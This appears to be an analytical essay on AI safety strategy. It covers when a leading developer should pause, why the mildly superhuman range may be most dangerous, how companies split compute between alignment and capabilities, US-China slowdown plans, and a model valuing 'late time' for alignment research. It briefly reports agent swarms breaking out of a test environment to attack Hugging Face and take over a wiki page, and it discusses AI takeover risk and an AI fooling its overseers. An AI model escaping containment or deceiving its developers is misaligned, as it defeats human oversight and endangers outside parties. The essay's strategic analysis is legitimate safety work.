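Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 2022 post on buying time, have drafted a plan for how a developer with a lead of 1 to 12 months should use it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes the plan, which supplements *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario. By default, the developer stops raising its systems' general capabilities once they can automate both AI research and technical safety work. Pausing earlier would produce less research per month, and pausing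 later would be more dangerous. The developer uses most of its lead during this pause but saves some, because its AI systems will need time to make their successors safe after people hand the work over to them.

If security is poor and Chinese developers depend mostly on models and algorithms leaked from American companies, a slowdown in the United States also slows China, so the United States loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early. American companies could then advance only as fast as China would have by itself, which might give them more time overall even if they never fully paused.

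Greenblatt and Larsen call their draft very rough, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome because so little time and effort would be available for safety. They also expect companies to do worse than the plan, probably by pushing past the point where they should pause and then keeping people nominally in charge until they are too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing.

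### The most dangerous range of capabilities

Cotton-Barratt expects the resources needed to make AI safe, relative to those needed to build it, to be low for AI about as capable as people, highest for mildly or moderately superhuman AI, and lower again for AI far beyond that.

Human-level AI has few ways to cause a catastrophe that humanity couldn't recover from. It would struggle to gain power of its own, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes enormous computing power. To steer an existing laboratory from within, it would have to fool a company that was watching for such attempts. By the time AI is far beyond human level, weaker systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment, and people should know much more about which approaches are dangerous.

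In the middle period, AI is capable enough to cause a disaster, but the methods for aligning it are still immature. Cotton-Barratt also thinks this is when one field of research is most likely to run far ahead of another. Before then, AI's ability to automate each field improves at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Much later, AI will probably be able to automate any field, and progress will depend on how developers divide their computing power. During the middle period, AI might automate capabilities research while still lacking the judgment that safety research needs.

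If he is right, extra time helps most around the point where AI begins to exceed human researchers, which is close to where Greenblatt and Larsen would pause. Earlier time would still be useful for preparation, especially for reaching political agreements that let developers make large sacrifices for safety later. AI might make those agreements easier to reach if it helps people coordinate better before the most dangerous range begins.

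Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and there are reasons to doubt it. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026) also describes a different swarm that took over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI failed to disclose. These incidents make it harder to assume that laboratories will contain their own systems, though they are far from an AI takeover. There is also doubt about how capable later systems will be at philosophy. One commenter gave only a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people want would, by default, be good enough at it to avoid causing a catastrophe. If such competence takes special effort, safety could continue to require a lot of resources for much longer than Cotton-Barratt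 expects.

### Why companies would give AI labor to alignment

Michael Dickens, who writes about risks from AI, has asked why companies would use human-level AI mainly for alignment when they assign most of their human researchers to capabilities. Any reason to give alignment most of the AI researchers should also apply to the human ones, and he expects companies to treat both alike. The company in second place will be only a few months behind, so the leader can always say that it must keep advancing capabilities for now.

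A company could answer that today's AI is far from dangerous and that the company will change course when the danger is close. Dickens says he would find this easier to believe if companies weren't already behaving recklessly. How companies have allocated computing power gives him some support. OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% it was promised, and safety got only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one sample week.

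One commenter replied to Dickens that companies might not have to change the share of resources they give to alignment. A company that always gave 5% would do far more alignment research once AI labor made those resources more productive, and this might be enough to keep pace with capabilities. The commenter also thought that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation, but that such a pause seemed unlikely.

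Carlsmith offers no clever remedy for a shortage of time or resources. Companies would have to invest enough, and someone would have to hold capabilities back for long enough.

A company could also pause alone and let its competitors overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation. The company would put all its resources into safety and offer its methods to whoever took the lead, and the sacrifice would show governments that it was serious about the danger. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that the new leader would apply those methods successfully, although they warn that this doubt is convenient for any company that wants to stay ahead. They think companies are very unlikely to do this, because chief executives will push hard to keep their lead.

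### What OpenAI did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn. It also tightened internal security after early evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do in cyberattacks. So a leading company under strong competitive pressure will sometimes pause training when its own systems seem dangerous.

These measures are weaker evidence that a company would use late time for alignment. A pause in training frees chips, but the company can use them to serve customers or run other experiments. Security restrictions may even slow alignment research if the restricted agents do much of it. If AI labor equaled 600,000 researchers, a two-week pause would provide about 23,000 researcher-years if all of that labor went to alignment, and about 1,400 if 6% did.

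OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, although it was the first model the company had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk. Days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, and called for outside auditors and government agencies to enforce them.

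In the same post, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defensive systems. Kahn considers this circular, because the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI would slow down once its competitors did. But as long as each company needs better defenses against the others' models, each has a reason to keep training smarter ones.

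Pachocki also expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their systems. This could produce late time even if companies have no special concern for humanity, because they have good commercial reasons not to release agents they can't supervise. But those agents would also do the company's alignment research, and if it paused because it doesn't trust them, it can't rely on much of their work.

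### What governments could add

A government can create more late time than a company's lead provides. In 2025, Greenblatt sorted possible futures by how much political will exists to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives the versions that appear in *AI 2040*:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each can check that the other is complying.
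- **Plan B:** The United States tries to sabotage China's AI development to gain time.
- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** Companies race to superintelligence.

*The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, describes Plan D as roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. The essay reports that Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. His later figures, for *AI 2040*, are about 45% and 19%. On the later figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point.

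These are one forecaster's judgments, and the 26-point difference can't be attributed to extra time alone, because Plan A also brings enforcement, more openness about research and greater willingness to apply existing safety methods. But Plan A would provide far more time than any company's lead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

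The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt himself says Plan A isn't likely to happen, but he thinks it is worth pursuing because even a partial or badly executed version would help. Mowshowitz responds to critics who think neither government would ever agree. Others worry that chips would pile up during the slowdown, so that a broken agreement would lead to an even faster race. The scenario addresses this worry partly by having each country able to destroy the other's computing power.

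Soares, who expected parts of alignment research to take decades, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and he prefers Plan S, a complete shutdown of the race to superintelligence. But he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The scenario doesn't recommend Plan S, on the grounds that a shutdown agreement would probably be unstable and hard to win support for. The dispute is partly about the quality of alignment research done with AI, since ten more years of it are worth much less if it leads people to the wrong conclusions.

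The head of CeSIA thinks American politics is far from Plan A, which in *AI 2040* depends on a deal with China by 2029. Forty members of Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities. That number had doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023, but according to the essay, only about three members had gone much further, such as by introducing bills. Concern about Anthropic's model Mythos helped produce an executive order, but the order nearly failed and didn't cover loss of control.

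### Comparing a chance of late time with early time

Nobody can be sure of getting late time, so its value has to include the chance that it never comes. Using the additive model, the expected amount of research is

p × t × (H + s × q × L),

where p is the chance of getting the late time, t is its length in years, and s is the share of AI labor that goes to alignment. As before, H is the number of human researchers, L is AI labor, and q is its value relative to human labor.

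Suppose a late month would have 600 human researchers and AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers, alignment would receive 20% of the AI labor, and q is 0.1. The month would then contain 1,050 researcher-years of useful work. With a 20% chance of getting the month, the expected value is 210 researcher-years, compared with 50 for an early month that is sure to be available.

The last column of the table shows how much someone would have to raise the chance of a late month to match the 10.5 researcher-years that one more person would contribute by doing alignment research for ten and a half years.

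| Share for alignment | Value of AI work (q) | Useful researcher-years in a late month | Value of a 20% chance | Increase in chance worth one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.01 | 80 | 16 | 13 points |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1,050 | 210 | 1 point |
| 100% | 0.5 | 25,050 | 5,010 | 0.04 points |

In the top row, a guaranteed early month is worth three times as much as a 20% chance of a late one. In the other rows, the 20% chance of a late month is worth more. The inputs are invented, but their range is realistic enough to show why people who agree about the arithmetic can still disagree about what to do.

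An early month isn't certain either, because somebody has to persuade companies or governments to delay. If an early month and a late month are equally likely, the late one is at least as good unless the AI systems' research does more harm than good. The 600 people work through both months, and in the late one the AI systems add whatever useful work they can. Adding a researcher is more dependable, because it doesn't require a company or a government to delay.

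If people have to do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, a late month is worth at most ten early ones, or 500 researcher-years. A 20% chance of a late month is then worth at most 100 researcher-years, which is still twice the value of a certain early month.

This calculation should also use the share of AI labor that alignment would get at a company that pauses, not the average company's share. Suppose one of five possible leaders would pause and give alignment half of its AI labor, while the other four wouldn't pause and would give it 5%. The average share is 14%, but the share during a pause is 50%, and only that share affects the value of late time. A company willing to give up its lead for safety is probably also willing to give safety more labor, so present shares may make late time look less valuable than it is.

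Few people are working to obtain late time. The CeSIA essay cites a 2025 estimate of about 56 full-time advocates on AI governance in the United States, compared with about 203 researchers. If those 56 people did alignment research for ten and a half years instead, they would contribute 588 researcher-years. Under the middle row's assumptions, a late year would contain 12,600 researcher-years, so the advocates would contribute as much if together they raised the chance of getting that year by about five percentage points. Under the top row's assumptions, they would have to raise it by 61 points, which is hardly plausible.

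The essay argues for at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. Its author runs an advocacy organization and says readers should discount the argument for that reason. The essay's estimate of the current number of advocates is more useful than its proposed ratio, because nobody has measured how much an additional advocate changes the chance of a slowdown.

Early advocacy is harder to replace later than early technical research, which AI systems may redo in minutes. The essay predicts that AI will speed up research much more than agreement between people, because officials need repeated conversations and support from several independent sources before they act. Finnveden similarly thought that the ability to slow down at the critical moment might depend on precedents and agreements made beforehand. A company that hasn't settled in advance who can order a pause, and on what evidence,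 could use up a one-month lead deciding.
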